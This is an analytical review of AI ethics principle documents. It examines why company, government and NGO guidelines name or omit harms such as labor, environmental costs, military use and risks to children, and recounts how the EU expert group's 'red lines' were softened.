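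Specialized documents can treat a subject in more depth than general ones. The Seoul text on military AI could address nuclear weapons because its participants had met to discuss war, and UNICEF has room to distinguish toddlers from teenagers. A general document with the same depth in every domain would be hundreds of pages long, and few engineers would read it. A token mention of children can also be worse than none if it lets a company claim to have dealt with the subject. Wang and colleagues describe the inclusion of children in current frameworks as close to a superficial gesture of compliance.

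Specialized documents have a narrow reach. The American and NATO principles govern how armed forces behave, but they don't directly bind a company that develops a general AI model and later sells it to a defense ministry. If that ministry used the model to suggest targets, the EU AI Act wouldn't apply because it excludes military use, and the Council of Europe's convention wouldn't apply because it excludes defense. UNESCO's rule on life-and-death decisions is voluntary and doesn't mention war. That leaves the developer's own policies and contracts, which is one reason Google's and OpenAI's changes to their weapons clauses, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, have attracted so much attention.

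Children are in a better position, because general rules still protect them. The EU AI Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age where this is likely to cause significant harm, and it requires providers of high-risk systems to consider effects on people under 18. But a developer of general-purpose AI can easily decide that guidance for children is meant for someone else. A company that makes an office chatbot may not realize, as the maker of a talking toy would, that UNICEF's guidance concerns it, even if many children use the chatbot for homework.

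UNICEF's *From principles to practice*, a report on discussions about applying the guidance, includes a proposal for a minimum level of protection in every product that children use, including those also made for adults. This would make developers of general products responsible for protecting children. But a company that wants to treat children differently has to find out which users are children, and checking ages can mean collecting more personal data from everyone.

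A general document can give specialized guidance more force without repeating it. It could name the domain, state one or two duties that apply to every developer, and refer to the longer text for the rest. UNESCO's 2020 draft came close to making such a referral for children and labor by listing UNICEF and the International Labour Organization among the bodies UNESCO would work with. The list included no disarmament body, so the draft didn't refer readers interested in weapons to any other source. The adopted text replaced the list with "relevant United Nations entities".

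## How authorship and incentives relate to what is named

AI principle documents from companies cover fewer topics than those from governments and non-governmental organizations (NGOs), and they are much less likely to mention sustainability. Governments write more about jobs than companies or NGOs do. Researchers have offered several explanations, including what each kind of organization considers its responsibility, companies' wish to avoid regulation, and the authors' profession, gender and country. Some of these fit the data better than others, but the sectors differ in so many ways that nobody has proved any of them.

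### Differences between sectors

The most detailed comparison comes from Schiff and colleagues, who grouped universities and professional bodies with NGOs.

| | Public sector | NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score per topic, from 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average length | 39 pages | 46 pages | 14 pages |
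| Openness of drafting | About three-quarters at least partly open, half highly participatory | Similar to the public sector | About three-quarters closed |
| Detailed discussion of a law | More than half | About one in three | About one in five |

A document counted as closed if a single organization or a small committee wrote it. It counted as highly participatory if many people or organizations contributed, for example through workshops or a public comment period.

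Companies' average score was low mostly because they left topics out. When they raised a topic, they treated it about as fully as governments did. An average of 0.76 across 25 topics is a total of 19 points. The average company document covered 12 topics, so it scored about 1.6 points on each, where 1 is a passing mention and 2 a developed discussion. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for governments and 1.6 for NGOs. Schiff and colleagues did their own version and got averages between 1.5 and 1.63 for all three sectors.

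Hagendorff found a much smaller gap between sectors. Industry guidelines covered 9.1 of his 22 topics on average, and guidelines from science covered 10.8. But he classed both editions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* as industry documents, and these covered 14 topics (tied for second in his table) and 18 (the most). Without them, the industry average falls to 6.8. Schiff and colleagues put the IEEE with the NGOs, which makes more sense for a professional association. With the IEEE left out of the industry group, both studies show that company documents are clearly narrower.

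### Document length and type

The average company document was about a third as long as the others, and Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the differences. Length could affect several rows of the table. The researchers judged openness only from each document's description of its own drafting, so a short statement without acknowledgments would count as closed even if hundreds of people had commented on it. A short statement also has little room to explain how a particular law applies to AI.

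Short documents can still cover many topics. The Beijing and Asilomar principles are shorter than Google's but cover about twice as many of Hagendorff's topics. Google's principles cover only six, as does IBM's guide, which is 4,488 words long. Google and IBM had room for more topics but chose not to include them.

Researchers can adjust for length by comparing only documents of similar length. But length is partly a choice, and if a company keeps its principles short to commit itself to as little as possible, this adjustment would hide the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

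The type of document also differs by sector. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) notes that many of the public-sector texts were broad policy strategies that included a discussion of ethics. A national AI strategy is partly an economic plan, so we would expect it to discuss jobs and growth. Comparing it with a company's list of principles exaggerates the difference between governments and companies.

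### Labor, the environment and military use by sector

*Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, a smaller study by Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, compared 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019. Sustainability appeared in eight of 14 documents from public bodies (57%), five of 14 from expert groups (36%) and two of 12 from companies (17%). One of the two company documents mentioned only sustainable social development, not the environment.

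The mix of sectors in a collection therefore affects how often a principle appears in it. Freedom appeared in 19 of the 40 guidelines, just under half, and no company mentioned it specifically. Without the company documents, the share would be 19 of 28, or 68%. Rudschies and colleagues object to treating the most frequent principles as the minimum that ethical AI requires, because a sector that names few principles can keep a topic out of the "common ground".

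The table in Hagendorff's preprint shows the affiliation of each of its 21 guidelines, which allows a rough comparison for labor and military use. The numbers below come from sorting the table's ticks by issuer.

| Issuer | Future of employment | Military use or arms race | Hidden costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and the OECD (3) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Academic and research groups (8) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
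| Companies and industry associations (6) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| IEEE (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *Beijing AI Principles* and *OpenAI Charter* (2) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These groups are so small that one more document naming a topic would change that topic's row. But research groups named employment less often than industry did, so companies aren't the only ones that neglect labor. Research groups named military use more often. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Rudschies and colleagues report sector differences for children.

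*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, which reviewed literature up to January 2023, goes further and claims that principles written by industry "entirely omit" the coming shock to the labor market, the regulation of AI and environmental sustainability. The other studies contradict all three parts of this claim. Hagendorff marked employment as a topic covered by two industry associations, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Partnership on AI. Rudschies and colleagues found one company that proposed sustainability in its full sense. Schiff and colleagues found that about one in five of the company documents they read discussed a specific law in detail. The review may have used other documents or a stricter threshold, but "rarely discuss" would be safer than "entirely omit".

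### Competing explanations

The main explanations make different predictions about who should name which harms.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Perceived responsibility | Governments name job loss, companies name harms to customers, and NGOs name failures of accountability |
| Reputation and avoidance of regulation | Companies make broad promises and avoid harms that would bring costly duties |
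| Existing law | Companies name harms that the law already requires them to prevent |
| Technical fixes | Drafters name problems that engineers can solve |
| Professional background | Computer scientists name technical problems, and social scientists name social ones |
| Gender | Groups with more women write more about care, welfare and relationships |
| Country | Drafters in poorer countries write more about outsourced jobs, data work and mining |

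### Perceived responsibility

Schiff and colleagues found roughly the pattern this explanation predicts. Public-sector documents emphasized unemployment and economic growth more than NGO documents did, and the gap with company documents was larger. NGOs paid more attention than companies did to accountability, misuse and misinformation. Companies gave relatively high priority to bias, consent and transparency, which concern the people who use their products or are subject to them.

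Many governments responded to automation by endorsing creative destruction, the process in which new industries replace old ones, and offered education and retraining to the people who lose out. They gave less attention to larger changes to the social safety net, and were less concerned with inequality and human rights than with unemployment. Government drafters seem to have seen job loss mainly as a problem of economic management.

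Some companies also expressed concern about unemployment but left the solution to public institutions. The Information Technology Industry Council, one of the two industry associations marked as covering employment, recommended expanding workforce training and adjustment programs.

Whether drafters felt responsible for a harm is a weaker explanation for the environment's omission. Companies decide how large their models are and often where to run them, so energy use is more clearly their responsibility than a national unemployment rate. Yet only two of 12 company documents mentioned sustainability. The drafters may have seen energy as a matter for the company's sustainability department, but similar reasoning could excuse any omission. The explanation needs evidence from outside the documents of what drafters felt responsible for, because otherwise researchers are inferring that from the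 documents and then using it to explain them.

### Motives and "ethics washing"

Schiff and colleagues argue that it is too simple to sort companies' motives for publishing AI principles into sincere and insincere, though critics often suspect companies of trying to improve their image or discourage regulation. They proposed six motives in a 2020 paper and refined them in *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022).

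| Type | Motive | Paired motive |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Social responsibility: promoting benefits and reducing harm | Competitive advantage: gaining an economic or political edge |
| Strategies | Strategic planning: guiding change inside the organization | Strategic intervention: influencing the outside world, including the law |
| Signals | Signaling responsibility: looking responsible, sincerely or not | Signaling leadership: looking like a leader in AI |

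An organization can have several of these motives at once. A company might want to reduce harm, win customers and delay a law, and its departments might disagree about which matters most. The researchers therefore treat the motives as ideal types and don't assign one to each document.

Governments have competitive motives too. Malta's strategy aims at "strategic competitive advantage in the global economy", and Mexico wrote of its pride at joining an "elite club" of countries with AI strategies. Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand and Tunisia all cited other countries' plans and presented their own as a way into the group. This could help explain why the same topics keep appearing, though nobody has tested it. A country that wants to join the group has a reason to copy the headings its members already use, so a harm missing from the early documents is likely to be missing from the later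 ones.

Ethics washing means trying to look ethical without acting accordingly. Schiff and colleagues mention Google as one company that critics have accused of it. Google's AI ethics board allegedly had no real power to veto projects, and the company abandoned it soon after people criticized its membership. Establishing ethics washing requires comparing what a company promises with what it does, so counting the topics in its principles is not enough.

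The counts offer slight evidence of signaling by companies. Social responsibility ranked first in every sector, but companies gave it and trust a higher priority relative to other topics. They also covered fewer topics and engaged less with the law. Schiff and colleagues suggest that signaling may partly replace real concern. But a sincere company writing a two-page document might also start with a broad promise and add little else.

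Companies' own writing gives clearer evidence of a wish to avoid regulation. In a 2018 book, Microsoft argued that AI needed to mature before governments could write rules for it, and estimated that this would take "more than a couple of years" but almost certainly less than two decades. Hagendorff argues that industry guidelines give lawmakers the impression that self-regulation is enough. He found that even Google's request for more concrete laws was vague.

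This motive explains why companies publish principles better than it explains which harms they leave out. A company that feared a law on the energy use of AI could promise to deal with the problem voluntarily. A company that wanted good publicity could make the same promise, since it would require little of the company. Staying silent makes sense mainly if drafters expected people to hold the company to its promise. A company could therefore name a harm to look good or omit it to avoid obligations, so an explanation that includes both incentives can fit almost any result.

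Corporate incentives also can't explain what is missing from documents that companies did not write. In the study by Rudschies and colleagues, six of the 14 public documents and nine of the 14 expert documents had nothing on sustainability.

### Existing law

Rudschies and colleagues suggest that companies may name principles the law already requires them to follow. Ten of the 12 company documents they studied included privacy, nine included non-discrimination and eight included safety or security. Laws cover all three, so promising them adds little to a company's costs.

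Existing law may help explain why privacy is named so often, but it doesn't explain why the environment is rarely named. Labor and environmental laws are also well established, so if this explanation were right, companies would name those subjects just as readily. The explanation also fits poorly with contestability, meaning that people can challenge an AI system's decision. European data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions, but only one of the 12 companies mentioned contestability.

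### Technical fixes

Hagendorff noticed that the most common topics are those for which engineers have developed, or could develop, solutions. Researchers have built tools that test models for bias, protect personal data and help explain a model's outputs. There is no comparable tool for low wages or job loss. Schiff and colleagues similarly describe several of the topics companies favor as ones that companies can claim to fix with technology.

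The idea explains why fairness and privacy are popular, but several results contradict it:

- Social responsibility has no technical fix, and it ranked first in all three sectors.
- Explainability is the subject of a large technical field, but only six of 12 companies mentioned it in the study by Rudschies and colleagues, compared with 13 of 14 public bodies.
- Accuracy and completeness are about as technical as a principle can be, and only two of 12 companies named them.
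- Engineers can reduce the energy that AI uses. *Ten Hard Problems* cites a 747-fold difference in carbon emissions between two training setups.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Companies may promise fairness because they have tools for it, or they may have built the tools because the public demanded fairness.

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark make the argument more convincingly in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*. They examined seven prominent statements published between 2015 and 2018, including those of OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and Axon, which sells equipment to the police. They used frame analysis to identify what each statement presents as the problem, who it suggests should solve it, and which options it leaves out.

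The study found that the statements treated AI ethics as a task for experts, mostly technical and sometimes legal. Experts would design better systems, while the public's role was mainly to be educated and surveyed. The statements also presented AI as inevitable. The Partnership on AI, for example, wrote that AI would "undoubtedly" disrupt the labor market. The statements never scrutinized business decisions as closely as design decisions. The preliminary *Montréal Declaration* mentioned the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies, but the principle that followed was about developing AI that reduces discrimination.

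On this account, drafters who focus on design are likely to notice harms that look like product flaws, such as biased software, and to overlook those that look like business decisions, such as cutting staff, paying data workers badly or selling to an army. The account can also cover energy use, because engineers can make a model more efficient while executives decide to build a much larger one. If everyone assumes that job losses are coming anyway, retraining is the natural remedy, since it helps workers adapt without questioning an employer's decision to replace them.

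Greene and colleagues also argue that none of the statements offered "not building" as an alternative. The closest was the *Toronto Declaration*, in which human rights groups ask companies to consider not deploying a system if the risk of discrimination is too high. The claim is slightly too strong, because in the *OpenAI Charter*, which they discuss, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Google also ruled out work on weapons in its principles, published just after their sample ended. The broader pattern still seems right, but it rests on seven hand-picked statements and Greene and colleagues' reading of them.

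### The authors' professions and gender

Hagendorff suggests that most guidelines omit artificial general intelligence (AGI) because computer scientists wrote them, and that people with technical experience tend to find the idea absurd. The *OpenAI Charter* fits this explanation poorly, since a leading AI laboratory wrote it and AGI is its main subject.

Profession may matter more for social harms. The guideline from a technical research community on fairness and accountability covers only five topics, and only AI Now's social researchers discussed hidden costs. But social or philosophical expertise doesn't guarantee attention to labor. *AI4People*, from a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, covers 14 topics but neither employment nor hidden costs, according to Hagendorff's preprint.

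Hagendorff's argument about gender draws on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who argued in the 1980s that men typically approach moral problems through justice and logic, and women through care and relationships. He sees the focus on accountability, privacy and fairness as a "male way" of thinking. In his published study, women made up 41.7% of the named authors, or 31.3% without the AI Now reports. For the technical guideline on fairness and accountability, one of the 13 named authors was a woman (7.7%).

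These percentages are sensitive to small changes in the sample because only 11 of the 22 guidelines have usable author counts, with 55 women and 77 men in total. Adding a single AI Now report, with 12 women and four men, raised the share of women from 37.1% in the preprint to 41.7%. AI Now accounts for 25 of the 55 women, so any effect of gender is hard to distinguish from the interests of one organization.

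AI Now's reports allow a small test of whether gender explains which harms are named. Women were four of the six authors in 2016 and three of the four in 2017, and neither report has a tick for hidden costs. The 2018 report does have one, although women were a smaller share of its authors (six of ten), so gender can't explain the change. A likelier cause is that Kate Crawford, one of AI Now's leaders, was studying the labor and materials behind AI at the time, and published work on them with Vladan Joler in 2018.

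Hagendorff's claim that almost none of the guidelines discuss welfare or social responsibility is also doubtful. In his own table, 16 of the 22 cover the common good, sustainability or well-being, and 11 cover solidarity or inclusion. The gender of drafters could still influence which harms they notice, but this evidence doesn't show that it did.

### The authors' countries

Less than 5% of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected came from Africa, Latin America and Oceania combined. Schiff and colleagues similarly found that rich countries and multinational companies dominated.

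Drafters' location seems to affect which harms they see. Schiff and colleagues report that India's strategy raised the risk that automation would return customer service and technical support work to wealthier countries. Mexico's strategy raised the same concern about manufacturing. A drafter in California or Brussels would have less reason to think of those workers. The researchers also suggest that rich countries' priorities could draw investment away from AI for agriculture, tourism and basic infrastructure.

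But both examples are government strategies, which tend to discuss jobs whatever the country. Organizations in rich countries can also notice distant harms, as AI Now and Fairwork did with data work. The collections contain too few documents from poorer countries to settle the question.

### What would separate the explanations

All of this evidence is correlational. Schiff and colleagues found that closed drafting and weak engagement with the law went together with narrower coverage, but they compared each feature with coverage separately. Company documents tend to be short, drafted in a closed process and weakly engaged with the law, so the comparison can't show which feature matters. Open drafting might add new topics, or organizations that already care about many topics might be more willing to consult people.

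Researchers could learn more by comparing companies with different interests. The companies that use the most energy to train AI should say the least about energy use if companies stay silent to avoid obligations, and the most if companies name the harms they feel responsible for. Researchers could make a similar comparison between companies that employ many data workers and those that employ few.

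Studying one organization over time would hold much of its culture constant. If a company dropped its weapons clause after it started selling to armed forces, and the same people still wrote its principles, incentives would explain the change better than authorship. Authorship would be the better explanation if new authors added a harm while the business stayed the same.

To further isolate the effect of authorship, researchers could randomly assign professionals to drafting groups with different mixes of professions, genders and countries, give every group the same brief and page limit, and compare the harms they name. Volunteers wouldn't face the pressures of a real company, so researchers would also need early drafts of real documents and drafters' accounts, which can show whether someone proposed a missing harm and who removed it.

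## How general wording hides particular harms

In practice, a promise to "do no harm" doesn't protect any particular group, because it doesn't identify who might be harmed, which practices are harmful or who is responsible. A company that makes this promise can correctly say that it covers harms involving workers, water, weapons and children, even if its AI principles mention none of them. General wording explains only some of the gaps in AI principle documents, since privacy and fairness are just as abstract and most documents name both.

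Suppose a company that has promised to avoid harm buys data from a supplier whose workers label violent images for low pay. To show that the company has broken its promise, a critic has to establish that the work harms the labelers and that the company is responsible for that harm, because the promise doesn't settle either question. The company can dispute both points and continue as before while sincerely endorsing the principle.

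Jobin and colleagues found that the 84 documents they reviewed often mentioned promoting good but rarely defined it. Companies tended to emphasize benefits to customers, while other issuers wrote of "humanity", "society" or "all sentient creatures". The documents also named different parties as responsible for AI's actions, including developers, designers, institutions and industry. Thirteen didn't specify an audience.

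### One principle at three levels

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) describes how developers can act on a high-level principle only after it has been turned into a mid-level norm and then a low-level requirement. They can't simply deduce the norm and the requirement from the principle, because both also depend on the technology, its use and local customs. Each step therefore needs its own justification, and people who agree on the principle may still disagree about the norm or the requirement.

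The table applies this to the principle "AI should benefit people and avoid harm". The norms and requirements are invented, and the numbers in them are arbitrary.

| Case | Norm | Requirement | Where serious disagreement begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labelers | AI companies should ensure decent pay and conditions for the people who label their data | The company buys labels only from suppliers that pay a local living wage, and an outside auditor checks payrolls every year | The norm |
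| A data center's water use | Data centers should not deprive their neighbors of water | During a drought, the operator takes at most one million liters a day from the public supply and publishes its meter readings | The requirement |
| A targeting system | AI should not attack people without a human decision | The developer sells only systems that need a named officer to approve each target, and the system logs every approval | The principle |
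| A child using a chatbot | Chatbots should not make children emotionally dependent on them | With users under 16, the chatbot never claims to miss them, and the company tests this before each release | The requirement |

Nobody can check the principle itself. Three of the norms are also hard to check, because people would first have to agree on what "decent", "deprive" and "dependent" mean. The targeting norm comes closer to being checkable because it rules something out. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) uses companies' pledges not to develop technology for autonomous weapons as an example of a principle specific enough to hold people to account, but adds that it applies to only one sector and "has many dissenters".

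Disagreement about the targeting system starts with the principle itself, because weapons are meant to hurt people. Some readers will think the principle forbids weapons, while others will argue that a more accurate weapon avoids harm by sparing civilians. With data labelers, disagreement starts with the norm, since a company can say that pay is the supplier's responsibility. Few people would defend taking a town's drinking water, so the dispute over the data center is mostly about amounts. Environmentalists could also disagree with each other, because cooling a data center with less water often takes more electricity.

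*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI companions gave isolated people meaningful support and eased some students' suicidal thoughts. A strict chatbot requirement might take that support away from a lonely teenager. But the paper also gives a good reason to mention children explicitly. It argues that the most important risk to minors is that a chatbot shapes what they expect from relationships before they can question it, which often leaves no sign in the conversation. A developer who took "avoid harm" to mean watching for distress would miss this risk.

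In all four cases, serious disagreement begins by the time the duty is specific enough to check. Drafters who need everyone's approval therefore have a reason to keep the wording more general than that. Four invented examples can't prove that drafters do this, but Whittlestone and colleagues make a similar argument about real documents. They write that most people can agree on phrases such as "the benefit of humanity" precisely because these involve few real commitments.

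### Different meanings under one heading

Counting principles can make documents look more alike than they are. Corrêa and colleagues compared how different documents define the same principle. On transparency, *ARCC: An Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence* calls for audits and gives individuals a right to know about the system. *A Practical Guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence* says people should be able to "look under the hood", with explanations suited to regulators, engineers or consumers, but its definition doesn't include audits or a right to know. Neither definition specifies who has to explain the system.

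Definitions of human-centeredness differ in whose interests they cover, which affects the harms they leave out. *Data, Responsibly* proposes that "the people" should determine how AI uses their data, and that the technology should benefit them. IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* asks designers to align AI with the values of "your user group". That group can include a child using a chatbot, but it usually excludes data labelers, families living near a data center and the people a weapon is aimed at, so a company could follow IBM's definition fully without considering them.

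Definitions of fairness also vary. A policy paper from the Internet Society connects fairness with social and economic opportunities for all, which could make job losses a question of fairness. A New Zealand document defines it as AI not unjustly harming people, so an employer could argue that layoffs harm people without being unjust.

Corrêa and colleagues found that only about 2% of the documents they read offered practical tools, such as self-assessment surveys and software for reducing bias. This is good evidence that such documents rarely tell developers how to comply, but it doesn't measure how specific the documents' requirements are. A document with a clear ban on autonomous weapons and no tools wouldn't be counted in that 2%.

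In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) collected 121 ways of putting AI principles into practice, including 28 pieces of software, 20 laws and regulations, and six checklists. They still concluded that effective tools and practical training were lacking. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) calls the gap between principles and practice persistent, but the studies it cites for this are from 2021 and 2022.

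### What agreement can conceal

Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people can sincerely disagree about what they require. A shared principle hides this disagreement until someone tries to apply it. Naming an area of harm, such as labor, doesn't solve the problem. An employers' federation and a trade union could both sign "AI should benefit workers" even if the employers had higher productivity in mind and the union wanted a veto over surveillance.

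The agreement may also be less independent than it appears. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that different groups might have arrived at the same principles separately, or might have read similar papers and copied one another. *From What to How* (2019) compares several prominent sets of principles and calls the consensus among them fragile, because the sets use different terms and have gaps between them. But it also argues that designing AI together would be harder without a common framework.

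### The case for general principles

General principles tend to outlast particular technologies. A detailed 2018 rule on facial recognition would have been little help with image generators, but "respect privacy" still applied to them. The OECD's principles are a good test because governments adopted them in 2019 and revised them in 2024, after the rise of generative AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the revision changed existing provisions substantially in one principle and slightly in the others.

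But one of the minor changes added "environmental sustainability" to a principle that already included "sustainable development". The OECD explained that the concern had become much more important over the previous five years. The principle kept the general phrase, but governments evidently didn't think it was enough to draw attention to the environment.

General wording also helps different cultures agree. In June 2019, leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Saudi Arabia as well as Western democracies, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text. A text that guaranteed workers the right to organize would probably have lost some of that support. General wording also leaves room for legitimate differences. Whittlestone and colleagues note that more individualist cultures may value personal privacy more than collectivist ones do.

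Making a rule more specific can also make it worse. A committee of the UK House of Lords proposed that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues object that some systems diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors but may not be able to fully explain their decisions. In some cases, patients might reasonably prefer the more accurate diagnosis.

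Defenders also see general principles as a first step toward law. Corrêa and colleagues cite Seger's *In defence of principlism in AI ethics and governance*, which argues that principles are a valuable starting point for discussing regulation and help bring cultural context into new rules. On this view, it is unfair to criticize principles for lacking the detail of regulations that people have yet to write.

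The history of medical ethics gives this argument partial support. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) cites the Belmont Report of 1978 in reply to critics who call AI principles meaningless. The report set out principles for research on human subjects after years of discussion. Mittelstadt describes both the report and the US National Research Act as responses to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. But the Act passed in 1974, before the report, so the example shows that principles can be useful alongside legislation, not that they lead to it.

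AI offers a more direct example. *OECD updates AI Principles*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the EU AI Act adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD therefore influenced a binding law, but through a technical definition rather than a promise to avoid harm.

Principles might also work by changing what professionals consider normal. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, in 1847, was paternalistic, but later versions gave more weight to patients' own choices. Mittelstadt accepts that shared principles have influenced doctors, but argues that AI developers lack medicine's common aims, professional history and means of discipline. He cites a meta-analysis of professional codes which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless the organization built it into its culture and actively enforced it.

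Companies could enforce their own principles through audits. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are often vague, but proposes that internal auditors use them as a standard when they examine a product before release. This could work fairly well for a specific principle such as avoiding unfair bias, but an auditor applying "avoid harm" would have no particular reason to check working conditions at a data-labeling supplier or how much water the company uses.

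*From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, which concerns defense, discusses a comparison between AI principles and constitutional ones. Constitutions contain very general promises and are still considered useful. But courts decide what a constitution requires in particular cases, and governments have to obey their rulings. AI principles have no equivalent, so when a company interprets its own promise to avoid harm, a data labeler who disagrees usually has nowhere to appeal.

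### The problem with lists

If drafters try to close the gaps by listing every harm they can think of, any harm they forget may look permitted. For example, a company that promises decent conditions for "data labelers and content moderators" could claim that the promise doesn't cover the people who write example conversations for its models. A general promise to everyone who works on the data would include them.

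Xu and colleagues describe the same problem with lists of vulnerable people. Developers can keep adding groups, such as minors, older adults, bereaved people, caregivers and refugees, each for a good reason, without reaching a natural end. The categories also overlap. In their example, a 78-year-old lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Applying the strictest matching rule would restrict this person the most, while applying the first matching rule would be arbitrary. Someone in serious danger who fits no category would get no protection.

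They propose instead that developers respond to five kinds of situation, such as emotional strain or growing attachment to the chatbot, and treat membership in a group as one reason for extra care. This is more flexible, but it is still a list, and it would be harder for an outsider to check than a rule about users under 16.

It may be impossible to write a complete list of moral rules. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, argues that nobody can spell out all the exceptions to a moral principle in a finite or reasonable way. Bioethicists have tried to resolve conflicts between principles by making them more specific, but if Furlan is right, they can never finish.

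Drafters can keep the general promise and add examples, as in "avoid harm, including harm to children, workers and the environment". The general wording still covers unlisted harms, and the examples, even if incomplete, give critics something definite to cite. Auditors might concentrate on the examples and neglect other harms, so the choice of examples would matter a great deal.

### Which gaps the wording explains

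General wording best explains why documents omit very specific harms, such as a data center's use of drinking water, because a two-page statement can't cover every domain in that much detail. General wording also helps explain why children are missing, because drafters may assume that "people" or "vulnerable groups" includes them.

General wording doesn't explain why whole domains are missing. "Protect the environment" and "respect workers' rights" are as short and general as "protect privacy". Privacy is also imprecise, and Jobin and colleagues found that documents often left it undefined. Corrêa and colleagues contrast a Chinese white paper, which they read as allowing AI to gather more data than people have agreed to, with an Indian discussion paper that calls for people to understand enough to consent effectively.

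A promise to avoid harm already covered privacy and fairness, but drafters gave them their own headings anyway. Some documents in Jobin's sample describe harm as discrimination or violation of privacy. If drafters thought a general promise was enough, they could have left these headings out. They chose to single out some harms and not others, perhaps partly because they preferred problems they had some idea how to solve, as Corrêa and colleagues suggest.

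The difficulty of reaching agreement is a better explanation for the lack of rules on weapons, since a ban is easy to write but hard to get everyone to sign. It poorly explains why the environment is often missing, because almost anyone could sign a general promise to protect it. Yet sustainability appeared in a smaller share of the documents Jobin reviewed than military use or an arms race did in those Hagendorff reviewed. The comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that drafters named the least controversial harms first.

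## Cases in which a harm was removed, added or defended

Counts of topics can show that a document doesn't name a harm. They can't show whether someone proposed naming it and lost the argument, but earlier drafts and participants' accounts sometimes can. Four of the five cases below concern military use: an EU expert group softened its "red lines" on AI, Google dropped a pledge not to build weapons, OpenAI dropped a ban on military use, and Anthropic kept two limits that the Pentagon wanted removed. In the fifth, the OECD's members gave the environment more prominence.

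### The EU expert group's red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) and asked them to write ethics guidelines. Two members had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the two held workshops and proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

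The wording became weaker with each version.

| Version | Heading | Status of the listed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, 2018 | "Red Lines for the application of AI" | They "should not happen on EU-territory" |
| Published draft, December 18, 2018 | "Critical concerns raised by AI" | Members disagreed about how far these uses raised concerns, and asked the public |
| Final text, April 8, 2019 | Critical concerns, listed among examples at the end | Readers should consider them carefully |

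*EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, gives the wording of the leaked draft. It shows that "red lines" was removed from the heading before the group published anything, so the more than 500 public comments on the December draft can't explain that change.

AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) warned that autonomous weapons could start an uncontrollable arms race and leave humans with almost no control, although it added that they might also reduce civilian harm. It supported a European Parliament resolution that called for a legally binding position on these weapons. The final guidelines still listed them as a concern, so a coder would mark military use as present in both versions and miss that the ban was gone.

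Metzinger blamed industry. In slides for a March 2019 event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 from industry, exactly half, because they included lobbying associations. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organization BEUC, told them that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby group, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. The head declined to comment. Pachl's account makes Metzinger's more credible, but both had lost the argument, and Metzinger was defending his own work.

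*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives a different account. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so she also had an interest in how people judged the result. She points out that the group adopted the text by consensus, every member signed it, and nobody used the right to write a dissenting opinion. She argues that consensus prevented any one set of members from imposing its views on the rest.

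But consensus also makes it hard to keep a passage that a determined minority opposes. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but supporters of the red lines would have struggled to outvote half the group. So Smuha's description of the procedure is compatible with Metzinger's account of who used it.

Metzinger overstated how much the group removed when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. As Smuha notes, the final text treats some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and says developers should not proceed with a system in its current form if there is no acceptable trade-off. The group did remove the list of forbidden uses, so developers now have to decide for themselves whether an autonomous weapon violates human dignity.

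Industry pressure is a poor explanation for the deletion of the December draft's section on long-term concerns, which included artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself. The final version has only a footnote recording that some members took these risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. Smuha adds that members argued about artificial general intelligence until the last hour of their last meeting, and that opinions often didn't follow the divide between industry and everyone else. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, writes that he worked unsuccessfully with Metzinger on text for the guidelines and shares his disappointment.

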